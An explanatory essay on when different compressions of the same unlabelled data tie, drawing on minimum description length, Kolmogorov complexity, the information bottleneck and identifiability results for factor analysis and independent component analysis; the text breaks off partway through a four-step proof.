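# Equally good compressions of the same data and spurious representations in unsupervised learning

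## What does it mean to compress a dataset, and when are two compressions equally good?

Unsupervised learning is machine learning on data without labels. In supervised learning, every example comes with a label, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and the system learns to reproduce the labels. An unsupervised method gets only the scans. It may sort them into groups, reduce each one to a short list of numbers, or learn to predict one part of a scan from the rest. Biologists use such methods to look for cell types that nobody has named yet, and developers train language models largely this way, by having them predict the next word of ordinary text.

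A representation of an input is whatever the method turns it into, such as a group label or a vector of numbers. MIT's *Representation Learning*, a chapter of course notes, defines a representation as a function from raw data to a new space in which later tasks become easier, and adds that some compressions are more useful than others. Without labels, it is hard to tell which. If a supervised system learns the wrong thing, we can count its errors against the labels. *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information* (2025) points out that in clustering, which sorts data into groups, the dataset contains no information about an ideal target. Unsupervised methods therefore need some other score, and many of the scores in use roughly measure how few bits it takes to describe the data with the help of the representation. Two representations can do equally well on that score and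 still imply different things about what the data contain.

### From probabilities to bits

Any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible. Grünwald illustrates this in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. The second records coin tosses, so the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order, so it can be compressed, but less than the first.

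An outcome to which a model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten, and a certain outcome takes none. A model that assigns 0 a probability of 4/5 uses about 0.32 bits for each 0 and 2.32 bits for each 1, so it compresses the third sequence to about 7,200 bits.

The rule reflects the scarcity of short codewords. For a decoder to know where one codeword ends and the next begins, no codeword can be the beginning of another. A codeword of length L therefore uses up a share 2^(−L) of all the available strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than one (the Kraft inequality). Probabilities have the same limit, so every probability model supplies a set of code lengths, and every valid code implies a probability model. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira,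 2026) surveys what this correspondence means for learning. It is especially direct in unsupervised learning, where accurate predictions give short descriptions of likely data and code lengths can serve as predictions. The code lengths a model supplies may include fractions of a bit, but arithmetic coding, a standard technique, encodes a whole sequence as a single number and loses only a bit or two to rounding.

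Structureless data hardly compress at all. There are 2^n sequences of n binary digits but far fewer short descriptions, so at most a fraction of about 2^(−k) of the sequences can shrink by more than k bits. For coin tosses, Grünwald puts the chance of saving more than 20 bits below one in a million, provided that one fixes the code before looking at the data. Someone who has already seen the sequence can design a code in which the single digit 1 stands for all of it.

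### Paying for the model

The two-part code closes that loophole. A sender first states the model and then states the data with the model's help, and the bill is

L(model) + L(data given model).

This total, in bits, is the description length. The minimum description length principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, recommends the model with the smallest total. Grünwald's standard illustration is fitting a curve to points. Through any n points there runs a polynomial of degree n−1, which leaves no errors to encode but has many coefficients to state, and which usually predicts fresh points badly. A straight line is cheap to state and leaves large errors. The sum is smallest somewhere in between. (The first term also depends on the language in which one states models, a choice that *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes as leaving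 considerable freedom.)

Clustering fits the scheme directly. *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) describes a sender who states the centre of each cluster, then a cluster label for each point, which takes roughly log₂ K bits for K clusters, and then a residual that corrects the centre to the exact point. Adding a cluster means encoding one more centre and using slightly longer labels, but it makes the residuals smaller. *Minimum Description Length Clustering to Measure Meaningful Image Complexity* (2023) refines the label length by using −log₂(n_k/N) bits for a cluster that holds n_k of the N points, so larger clusters have shorter labels. The popular k-means algorithm minimises the squared distance between points and centres for whatever K the user picks, and it doesn't count the bits needed for the labels or the centres.

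An autoencoder is a neural network with a narrow middle layer. Its encoder reduces the input to a few numbers, called the representation, and its decoder reconstructs the input from them. Training reduces the difference between the input and the reconstruction. The decoder corresponds to the model. This compression is lossy, whereas Grünwald considers only codes from which the receiver can recover the data exactly. The usual training loss does not count the bits needed for the decoder's weights or for the precision of the representation, and it uses squared error in place of the number of bits needed to correct the reconstruction exactly. Two autoencoders with the same reconstruction error may therefore have different description lengths.

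Next-token prediction comes closer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its training loss sums −log p over the text, which is the text's code length. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) paired language models with arithmetic coding and tested them on one gigabyte of Wikipedia. Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, compressed the text to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip, a common compression program. Including the model itself, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, raised Chinchilla's figure to 14,008.3%. For a network of 3.2 million parameters trained on the first tenth of the same file, including the model raised the figure only from 17.0% to 17.7%.

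Evaluators often leave out the parameters. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), for instance, scores language models by the ideal code length of documents and explicitly excludes the bits needed to store the model. This does little harm when comparing two networks of the same size, since that number is about equal for both. But it means that a claim of better compression often concerns only the second term of the sum.

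### Twenty columns and two hidden bits

Suppose a table has 1,000 records and 20 columns, and every entry is 0 or 1. Two independent coin flips, A and B, determine each record. Columns 1 to 10 all repeat A, and columns 11 to 20 all repeat B. A and B are latent variables, meaning quantities that a model uses to explain the data but that nobody observes directly. The 20 columns are the observables, the measured variables that the model has to explain. Copying the table digit by digit takes 20,000 bits.

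A model can sort the records into two groups and treat the columns within each group as independent, as simple clustering models do. If it groups by A, it uses one bit per record for the label, which determines columns 1 to 10. Within each group, columns 11 to 20 still look like ten separate coin flips and take ten bits. The total is 11 bits per record, or 11,000 for the whole dataset. Stating the model adds about 60 bits, enough to specify for each group and column whether the entry is always 0, always 1 or a coin flip. If the model groups by B, the two halves of the table swap roles and the total is the same.

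No other way of dividing the four kinds of record into two groups compresses the data as well. Separating one kind from the other three takes about 14,600 bits. Grouping by A XOR B, a bit that equals 1 when A and B differ, takes 21,000 bits, more than using no model, because every column is still evenly split between 0s and 1s within both groups.

| What the model states for each record | Labels (bits) | Columns (bits) | Total, without the model (bits) |
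|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| A | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| A XOR B | 1,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 |
| A and B | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| A and A XOR B | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

The two 11,000-bit groupings agree on about half of the records, as two unrelated coin flips would. Knowing a record's A group doesn't help in guessing its B group, so the two summaries contain different information and neither can be computed from the other. Real data can also have more than one equally valid grouping. The benchmarks in *Universal Guideline-Driven Image Clustering via a Hybrid LLM Agent* (2026) include pictures of fruit, which can be sorted by colour or by species, and playing cards, which can be sorted by number or by suit.

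A and B conflict only because the model is limited to one bit per record. With two bits, it can encode both A and B, which determine all 20 columns, using 2,000 bits in total. It can also encode A and A XOR B instead. The receiver then copies the first bit into columns 1 to 10, combines the two bits to recover B, and copies B into columns 11 to 20. The labels again take 2,000 bits. Only the decoder differs, and the sender transmits it once, however many records there are.

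There are 24 ways to match the four kinds of record to the four two-bit codewords, and all of them use 2,000 bits for labels. Eight are (A, B), possibly with the order swapped or a bit's 0 and 1 exchanged, changes that nobody would count as a disagreement. The other sixteen all contain A XOR B. The pairs (A, B) and (A, A XOR B) hold the same information, but their individual variables do not all correspond.

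A and A XOR B each match B on about half of the records, so a researcher who compares summaries one variable at a time can easily mistake one disagreement for the other. B cannot be recovered from the A grouping, but a single XOR recovers it from A and A XOR B. The harm in the second case comes from reading the variables singly. Someone who takes A XOR B for B will be wrong half the time, and someone who flips the first bit of the code while holding the second fixed will change all 20 columns instead of the expected ten. Extra assumptions about how latent variables produce the columns can favour (A, B), but the bit count alone hardly does.

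### The optimistic view

In a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that good compression explains why unsupervised learning works. His ideal compressor replaces a dataset with the shortest program that outputs it. The length of that program is the dataset's Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, Sutskever argued that large neural networks trained by gradient descent approximate this ideal compressor.

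The transcript in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes compressing an unlabelled dataset X together with the data Y of a task that matters to the user. A good compressor will use patterns in X to shorten Y, and the saving over compressing them separately measures the structure they share. A near-ideal compressor achieves almost all of the possible saving, so even if X turns out to be useless for the task, no other compressor could have made much better use of it. As evidence, Sutskever pointed to iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which networks learned to predict the next pixel of an image. The better they predicted, the better a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to a network's internal activations) could identify what the image showed.

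For the 20-column table, the argument resolves the first disagreement if the compressor is ideal. An ideal compressor would reduce the data to 2,000 bits rather than stop at 11,000, and would then represent both A and B, so it could support any task that depends on either. A real network with limited capacity may have to leave something out, as the one-grouping model does, and the choice between A and B then remains unresolved.

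The argument explains much less about the parts of a representation. Sutskever acknowledged that his theory gives no reason why representations should be linearly separable, meaning that a linear probe can read them. This gap matters in the table's example, where a linear probe can read B directly from the pair (A, B), but no linear classifier can compute B from A and A XOR B, even though those two values determine B.

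### Exact ties and near ties

Two summaries are in an exact tie when their scores are equal. Grouping by A and grouping by B tie exactly if the code treats every flip as fair. The two-bit pairs also tie exactly if the decoder lists each column's value under each of the four codewords, which takes 80 bits for either pair. In a language with a short instruction for copying a bit, (A, B) needs a few bits less, and the exact tie becomes a near tie.

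A near tie is a pair of scores too close for the data to separate, but the gap in bits can be misleading. Suppose the model estimates its probabilities from the sample, and A equals 1 in 520 of the 1,000 records while B equals 1 in 500. Grouping by B now takes about 10 fewer bits, because the ten columns it has to encode one by one are slightly lopsided. A 10-bit difference would ordinarily be strong evidence, since it corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1 between two models, but here it comes from chance variation in the sample. Nothing in the source favours B, so the next 1,000 records are as likely to favour A.

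The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon effect" in 2001 for cases in supervised learning where several models describe the same data equally well. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the standard definition of a Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss is within a user-chosen tolerance ε of the best model's loss. *The Rashomon Effect for Visualizing High-Dimensional Data* (2026) extends the idea to unsupervised methods that draw complex data as a flat map of points. There is rarely a unique correct map, and many different maps preserve the data's structure nearly equally well.

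The set of compressions that are almost equally good can be enormous. Network analysts often look for communities by maximising modularity, a score that compares the number of links inside groups with the number expected by chance. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2009) reports that there are typically exponentially many structurally different partitions with scores very close to the best.

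### Three kinds of spurious representation

A tie does not make either summary spurious, since A and B are both in the table. A representation is spurious when it does not track what its user takes it to track, and the fault may lie in the sample, the data collection, or the analysis.

A chance pattern is a regularity in the sample that is absent from the source. If we add 200 columns of coin flips to the table, the column that best matches A will agree with it on about 540 of the 1,000 records.

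A dataset artefact is a real regularity that comes from how the data were collected or processed. Suppose each record describes a medical image, A marks whether the patient has the disease, and B marks which of two scanners took the image. A user who gets the B grouping and reads it as separating sick patients from healthy ones has a spurious representation. Describing the data takes 11,000 bits with either grouping, and more records from the same hospital will not make one description shorter than the other.

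A method artefact is a pattern that comes from the analysis rather than the data. An algorithm set to find two clusters will split a featureless cloud of points in two, and changing the seed, the number that sets its random choices, may move the split. Community detection has the same weakness. According to *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG* (2026), partitions of real metabolic networks with near-optimal modularity can disagree even about which nodes belong to the largest groups, and random seeds and tie-breaking rules affect which partition the analyst sees more than genuine structure does.

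## Does the shortest description single out one summary?

In 1968 Chris Wallace and David Boulton proposed that the best way to classify a set of things is the one that gives the shortest record of all their measured attributes. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, trace how mathematicians have since developed an ideal version of this proposal, which allows every model that a computer program can describe. The ideal version removes many of the ties that practical scores leave, because it isn't limited to a crude code or a short list of models. But its ranking of close rivals depends on the language used to describe them, and the model it selects can have almost nothing to do with the data.

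### Complexity and its constant

Sutskever's ideal compressor relies on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a binary string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x on a universal machine, meaning a computer that can simulate any other.

The definition mentions a machine, so the choice of machine might seem to decide the result. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant C such that

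|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ C for every string x.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program on V that imitates U. Putting it in front of any program for U lets that program run on V. The interpreter has a fixed length, so C depends on the two machines and not on x. In *Algorithmic Statistics*, Gács, Tromp and Vitányi conclude that one can view complexity as an absolute and objective measure of the information in a string.

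That is reasonable for the size of a single large string, but much less reassuring when two summaries have similar lengths. Suppose they take 400 and 410 bits in one language. A second language lacks an instruction that the first summary uses, and defining it adds 60 bits. The second language also has a built-in instruction that shortens the second summary by 30 bits. The lengths are now 460 and 380 bits, so the second summary is shorter. If the interpreters between the languages take 200 bits each way, the theorem allows each length to change by up to 200 bits and the gap between them by up to 400.

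The constant can also be very large. We can modify any universal machine so that the one-digit program 0 prints a summary of our choice, while 1 followed by an old program runs the old program. The new machine is still universal, and the theorem does not exclude it. The chosen summary now has a one-bit program, and the shortest program for any other summary is at most one bit longer than before. An interpreter for the new machine that runs on the old one has to contain the chosen summary, so C is about as large as that summary's complexity on the old machine.

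### Separating structure from noise

Even on an agreed machine, the shortest program for a dataset is a single block of code, with nothing to mark which part describes structure and which part records accidental details. Gács and colleagues compare the problem to a painting, in which the relevant information may be the scene, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on the viewer's interest.

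In the 1970s Andrei Kolmogorov suggested a criterion that makes no reference to anyone's interest. A model is a finite set S that contains the data x. The first part of the two-part code is then a program for S, which takes K(S) bits, and the second is the position of x in a list of the members of S, which takes log₂|S| bits. Kolmogorov's structure function records the smallest set available on each budget of k bits:

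h_x(k) = the minimum of log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ k.

Grünwald's irregular sequence x has 10,000 binary digits, exactly 2,000 of which are 1s. When the model can use only a few bits, the best model is the set of all sequences of that length, and specifying x's position in the set takes 10,000 bits. Using about 13 more bits to specify the number of 1s narrows the set to sequences with exactly 2,000 of them, and the position then takes only about 7,200 bits. After that, each extra bit in the model halves the remaining set, which saves one bit in the position and leaves the total unchanged. The curve descends at this rate until the set contains only x.

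An algorithmic sufficient statistic is a shortest program for a set whose two-part total is within a small constant of K(x). The data are then a typical member of the set, with no regularity left for a better model to capture. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) points out that the set containing only x also qualifies, but its program contains all the noise. The minimal sufficient statistic is the shortest of these programs. For the sequence above, it specifies the length and the number of 1s. If the 1s fell on every fifth digit instead, the set of sequences with that length and number of 1s would no longer qualify, because the sequence would have a far shorter description.

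This criterion rules out some spurious models that would pass a test of fit. Vereshchagin and Shen give the example of a random n-bit string x and the set of all n-bit strings except y, where y is a random string unrelated to x. The set fits well because x is a typical member of it. But the program for the set has to contain y, which adds about n useless bits to the total description length.

Rival researchers can also compare totals, since anyone can add the length of a program to the length of a position, whereas how typical the data are of a proposed model can't be computed. Vereshchagin and Shen report theorems showing that minimising the total also finds a model of which the data are typical, up to terms that grow with the logarithm of the data's length. For some strings, no model much simpler than the string itself works well. A random process almost never produces such a string, and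 Vereshchagin and Shen treat whether they occur in the real world as a philosophical question.

### How many best models can there be?

If a string has 2^k different models with the same complexity and the same size, then it also has a model of that size whose complexity is about k bits lower. So when many models are equally good in this sense, none of them is the best. The proof constructs the better model rather than selecting it from the original 2^k.

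No model is better than the optimum, so the number of models that tie exactly for best cannot grow exponentially with the length of the data. But the number of acceptable models can double with each extra bit of description length we accept, so models within 20 bits of the best could outnumber the best ones a million to one.

The summaries that remain exactly tied may still contain different information. For a random string of n digits, one summary is the set of all strings with the same left half, and another is the set of all strings with the same right half. Describing either set takes n/2 bits, and locating the string within it takes another n/2 bits, so both are sufficient. They contain different information because the halves are independent. Requiring the smallest model rules out both sets, and so neither half counts as structure, because the set of all n-digit strings is also sufficient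 and takes very few bits to describe.

Gács and colleagues noted that data may have more than one minimal sufficient statistic. According to later results in Vereshchagin and Shen's survey, these models hold nearly the same information if any appreciably simpler model would do clearly worse. A short program can then compute a minimal model from any other sufficient model, minimal or not.

So the ideal theory largely rules out ties between best models with different information. It doesn't determine how to divide a model into parts, and its guarantee covers the set but not the position of the data within it. In the 20-column table, for instance, the minimal model is the rule that the columns repeat in two blocks of ten, and the coin flips that a user would read as group labels count as noise.

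### A unique model that explains nothing

The survey's account of what these essentially unique models contain depends on a construction that does not use the subject matter of the data.

For any number m, an algorithm can list every string of complexity at most m, in whatever order it finds them. The number of strings on the list, Ω_m, can be written as a sum of distinct powers of two, and the list can be split into consecutive blocks of those sizes. A list of 13 strings, for example, splits into blocks of 8, 4 and 1. The block that contains x is a model of x, since it is a finite set containing x. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that for any model of x, a block from one of these lists does about as well, and a short program can compute that block from the model. So wherever the best model is essentially unique, it must hold the same information as one of these blocks.

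A block that takes i bits to state is equivalent to Ω_i, the number of strings with complexity at most i. This number is a fact about computer programs in general and depends on the data only through i.

Vereshchagin and Shen illustrate the consequence with the restoration of an old, scratched recording. Two unrelated recordings could lead to the same first part of the description, even though one would hope to find the music and the general character of the noise there, and the individual scratches in the second part. "This looks like a failure", they write. The shortest description singles out one summary, but a spurious one for anyone who wanted to know about the music.

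One proposed solution is to allow only strong models. A model is strong if a short program computes it from the data and also halts on every other input. Strong models are essentially the cells of a simple partition, which sorts all possible strings into non-overlapping classes. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by a classification. For some strings, the requirement favors a natural model over the blocks, because no block of similar complexity and size is strong, but for others it excludes every model that does well. Vereshchagin and Shen call the idea an attempt and say that a big gap separates the whole theory from machine learning practice.

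### Similarity needs a bias

The choice of language affects more than a constant in a theorem. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if every possible property counts equally, any two distinct things are as similar as any other two. He called this the ugly duckling theorem.

If each property is identified with the set of birds that have it, an ugly duckling U and two ordinary ducklings D and E give eight properties, including one that no bird has and one that all three have. D and E share two of these, the one that only D and E have and the one that all three have. U and D also share two, the one that only U and D have and the one that all three have, and the same holds for U and E. In general, n things give 2^n properties, and any two things share 2^(n−2) of them.

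The count itself gives no reason to weight some properties more than others. Calling "being U or D" contrived and "being an ordinary duckling" real may be right, but it already gives one property more weight. Description length also weights properties. A property with a short name adds little to the length of a model's description, so it shapes the grouping more than a property that needs a long definition. The choice of language is therefore the inductive bias, the part of a method that makes it prefer one solution over others that fit equally well.

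Nelson Goodman made a similar point in the 1950s with an invented colour word. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Bleen is the same with green and blue swapped. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the two words fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds not examined before t.

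"Grue" looks like the longer idea because English defines it in terms of green, blue and a date. A speaker who grew up with grue and bleen would define green as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, using the same date and just as many words. Each language gives its own colour the shorter code. (B and A XOR B in the 20-column table have the same symmetry, since each is the XOR of A and the other.)

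### When the score ignores which items are merged

Some compression measures don't depend on a description language, because they count bits of information without writing out a model. The information bottleneck is a well-known example. It compresses an input X into a representation T while trying to keep the information X contains about a second variable Y, such as the class of an image. I(X;T) is the number of bits T carries about X, and I(Y;T) is the number it carries about Y. The best representations have the largest I(Y;T) for a given limit on I(X;T).

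*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the bottleneck measure does not favour merging similar classes when each input has exactly one correct class. In that case, the summary T can never carry more bits about the class Y than about the input X, and any grouping of whole classes reaches this limit. A grouping's score depends only on how often each group occurs. If a bottleneck is trained on equal numbers of photographs of border collies, golden retrievers and teapots, merging collies with teapots scores exactly as well as merging collies with retrievers.

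Another optimal solution is even less useful. In it, T equals the correct class with some probability and a fixed blank symbol otherwise, so it compresses by discarding the class at random, without grouping anything. Adjusting the probability gives an optimal representation at every level of compression up to the point where T carries the full class.

Kolchinsky and colleagues then trained neural networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a two-unit hidden layer as the bottleneck. Training with the usual objective, I(Y;T) minus a multiple of I(X;T), produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, ten separate clusters, and total collapse. Squaring the compression term produced intermediate groupings. In one run, the network put the digits 1 and 7 in clusters of their own and merged the remaining eight. Other runs with the same setting merged different digits.

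The ten digits are about equally common, so all 45 ways of grouping them into sets of 8, 1 and 1 score nearly the same, at roughly 0.92 bits on both quantities. A grouping that isolates 1 and 7 can't be computed from one that isolates 3 and 5, so the tied groupings carry different information. The exact argument requires the class to be a function of the input. If the relation is slightly noisy, the trivial solutions are only approximately optimal, and the argument does not extend to problems with substantial noise.

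### What the replies can remove

Defenders of the shortest description can reply that nobody uses a machine with a favoured summary built in, or a language with a word for grue. Allowing only reasonable languages does remove the reversals that depend on a purpose-built instruction. But reasonable languages still differ in what they can express briefly, so which of two summaries is shorter can still depend on the language when the gap in length is smaller than the constant for translating between languages. The restriction also has no effect on the MNIST groupings, whose scores do not depend on a language. And it requires a prior judgement about which properties are natural, which is part of what finding the shortest description was supposed to establish.

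A better reply is that constants matter less as data accumulate. Suppose one model saves 0.01 bits per record over another, and changing the description language can shift the gap by at most 2,000 bits. After 200,000 records the saving exceeds any such shift, and all the languages under comparison favor the same model. More data therefore settles every near tie in which one model predicts better by a steady margin. It also removes chance advantages, which do not grow in proportion to the data. But if the saving per record is zero, more records do not break the tie. Two groupings that shorten the data by the same amount stay tied, as do two codes that hold the same information in different parts. Green and grue stay tied as long as all the observations come from before t.

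The third reply is to limit computation, since Kolmogorov complexity allows a program to run for any length of time, which no real learner can do. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose minimising description length only over models that run within a given computational budget. They call the information in the model that achieves this minimum epiplexity. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) describes it as the length in bits of the time-bounded program that minimises description length. The rest of the description is time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to an observer with that budget. Finzi and colleagues make a rough estimate of epiplexity from the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss.

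A time budget excludes the empty models of algorithmic statistics. Those models are blocks from a list of every string of complexity at most m, and producing the list takes a number of steps that grows faster than any computable function of m, so no realistic learner could use them. A budget can also favour models with recognisable parts. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules switch cells on a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited time can predict everything by running the rules, but one with less time does better to learn the moving shapes that emerge and how they interact.

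The budget also breaks some other ties. Describing X before Y or Y before X gives the same total information for an unlimited observer, but the order can matter for a limited one. Language models, for example, learn English better from left to right than backwards. Finzi and colleagues report cases where an ordering of the data led to worse training loss, and therefore worse compression, but left more structure in the model and improved its performance on unfamiliar data.

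However, a compute budget does not separate two codes that differ only by an XOR, because computing an XOR takes almost no time. Someone also has to choose the size of the budget, and that choice affects what counts as structure. The output of a good pseudorandom generator looks like pure noise to an observer without the key, but an observer with enough computing power could find the short program behind it. Finzi and colleagues also say that epiplexity does not take into account whether the structure it measures is relevant to a particular task.

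### Natural kinds or useful groups

Philosophers have long asked whether a grouping can be correct apart from anyone's purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts natural classifications with conventional ones, whose boundaries we fix ourselves. Chemical elements are a common example of natural kinds, while the boundary between small and large parcels is conventional.

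In 2023 the philosopher David Watson brought clustering into this debate by arguing that we learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms or something very much like them, as Mollema (2024) recounts in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*. His view of kinds is pragmatic, and he did not claim that a natural kind is simply whatever such an algorithm would find. An algorithm that sorts photographs of pets may separate cats from dogs when it uses two clusters and separate breeds when it uses four, and Watson considers each result the right answer to a different question.

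Tom Sterkenburg objected that the algorithm may contribute little to the discovery. People have to choose the data and a measure of similarity beforehand and test the resulting groups afterwards. Clustering also lacks the kind of theoretical guarantee that supports supervised learning. Watson answered that he had meant only to show that clustering is an essential part of any effort to identify natural kinds, according to *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a post from HLRS, a computing centre in Stuttgart.

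The results on description length support Sterkenburg's view of what an algorithm can establish alone. In every case above, the preference for one grouping over another came from a language, a restriction on the permitted models or a limit on computation. In the pet example, if the breeds really differ, four clusters will eventually give the shorter description, because with enough photographs the length added by stating two extra clusters becomes negligible. However, a user who wanted to tell cats from dogs would still be right to ask for two clusters.

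The groups need not be arbitrary even when the shortest description isn't unique. Cancer researchers who cluster tumours by gene activity often then compare patients' survival across the groups. If they formed the groups without using the survival data, a clear difference in survival is evidence that the groups reflect something medically important, though an equally short description of the same tumours might have reflected something else.

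## Why can the data alone fail to show which latent variables are real?

More records break a tie between two models only if one of them predicts the records better. A model is identifiable when two different settings of its parameters never give the observables the same distribution, so that enough data will always separate them. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, write the condition as

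if P_θ₁(x) = P_θ₂(x) for every x, then θ₁ = θ₂.

They illustrate this with two models of a coin. In the first, the only parameter is the probability of heads, which we can estimate from enough tosses. In the second, a computer draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives the same chance as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, and we can't distinguish them however many times we toss the coin. A better fitting algorithm wouldn't help, because the problem is in the model.

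In practice, researchers relax the definition to ignore harmless differences, such as the order of the latent variables or their units.

### A rotation that leaves no trace

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal variables, each with the familiar bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The joint density of the original pair is (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the point's distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance, so u² + v² = z₁² + z₂². It also preserves area, so the density needs no correction. The new pair therefore has density (1/2π) exp(−(u² + v²)/2), which means that u and v are also independent standard normal variables.

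Suppose the observables are a linear mixture x = Az. Another model can use u and v as its latent variables, with a matrix that first undoes the rotation and then applies A. Both models give every x the same density, so they have the same likelihood and the same code length on every dataset. The two matrices have the same number of entries, and any difference in the number of bits needed to describe them depends on incidental details, such as which one has rounder numbers.

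The two pairs divide the same information differently, and rotating u and v back recovers z₁ and z₂. But u has a correlation of only 0.71 with each original variable, so someone who reads it as z₁ misattributes half of its variance, which comes from z₂. Rotating by any other angle works as well as rotating by 45 degrees, so the tied models form a continuum.

Users of factor analysis met this problem decades ago. Factor analysis explains many observed variables by a few hidden factors plus noise, x = As + n. Given pupils' test scores, one psychologist might report a verbal ability and a numerical ability, while another might rotate the factors and report an overall ability and a leaning towards numbers over words. If the factors are Gaussian, both accounts fit equally well. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, a Gaussian distribution is fixed by its means and covariances, and there are too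 few of these to determine the matrix A. Ten variables have 55 distinct variances and covariances, while a ten-by-ten matrix has 100 unknown entries. A researcher who only wants to reduce the data to fewer dimensions may still get a unique answer, because rotating the factors doesn't change the space they span.

### Sources that are not Gaussian

Linear independent component analysis (ICA) also assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent latent variables, called sources, but it requires the sources to be non-Gaussian. Neuroscientists use it to separate sources of brain activity that are mixed in their measurements.

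Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and each is uniform, meaning that every value in its range is equally likely. Their joint distribution fills a square evenly. After a 45-degree rotation, the new axes u and v point at the square's corners, so v must be 0 when u takes its largest possible value. This makes u and v dependent, although they are still uncorrelated.

The change also shows in the excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a variable, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian variable and −1.2 for a uniform one. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, derives that if the sources have variance 1 and the squared weights add up to 1, a mixture's excess kurtosis is the sum of each source's excess kurtosis times the fourth power of its weight. Here each weight is 1/√2, with fourth power 1/4, so u has an excess kurtosis of (−1.2)/4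 + (−1.2)/4 = −0.6. Other angles give values between −0.6 and −1.2, and only the original axes give −1.2. For Gaussian sources the value is 0 at every angle.

Description length now also distinguishes the models. A model that treats u and v as independent needs about 0.44 bits more per record than one that uses the true sources, or about 440 bits more over 1,000 records.

The general proof doesn't depend on kurtosis. If several variables are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum with one term for each variable, so differentiating it with respect to two different variables gives zero. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that genuine mixtures of independent sources can meet this condition only if the second derivatives of the sources' log densities are constant, which is true only of Gaussians. The sources can still be identified if only one is Gaussian, but two or more Gaussian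 sources can be rotated among themselves. Forré gives an example where the proof applies but the kurtosis test fails. A variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3, and a and −a with probability 1/6 each, has an excess kurtosis of exactly 0 but isn't Gaussian.

Linear ICA cannot determine the order, scale or sign of the sources, or any constant shift in them. It also assumes the mixture is linear, which is rarely safe for images or text.

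### Curved mixtures bring the ties back

In nonlinear ICA, the observed data are x = f(s), where f can be any smooth, invertible function and the sources s are independent. In 1952 Georges Darmois published a construction which shows that the sources in this model cannot be identified from x alone, and Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised it slightly in 1999. The construction assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, with no time order or extra labels.

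Given people's heights and weights, for example, we can compute the percentile of each person's weight among people of the same height. At every height these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the percentile is independent of height. Height and this percentile together determine weight, so replacing weight with the percentile loses no information. We could equally have started from weight and computed a height percentile, or started from weight divided by height squared. Each choice gives two independent components that fully explain the data. We can then transform each component separately to have any distribution we like, including that of the true sources, so even knowing the sources' exact distribution would not let us identify them.

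Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result for neural networks. A representation is disentangled if changing one true latent variable, such as the position of an object in a picture, changes only one variable in the representation. They showed in Theorem 1 that if z consists of at least two independent latent variables with a joint density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every variable in f(z) depends on every variable in z almost everywhere.

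The proof builds such a function in four steps.

1. Replace each latent variable by its percentile, which gives independent uniform variables.
2. Replace each percentile by the standard normal value at that percentile, which gives independent standard normal variables.
3. Multiply the result by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The variables are still independent and standard normal, but each is now a blend of all the old ones.
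4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distributions.

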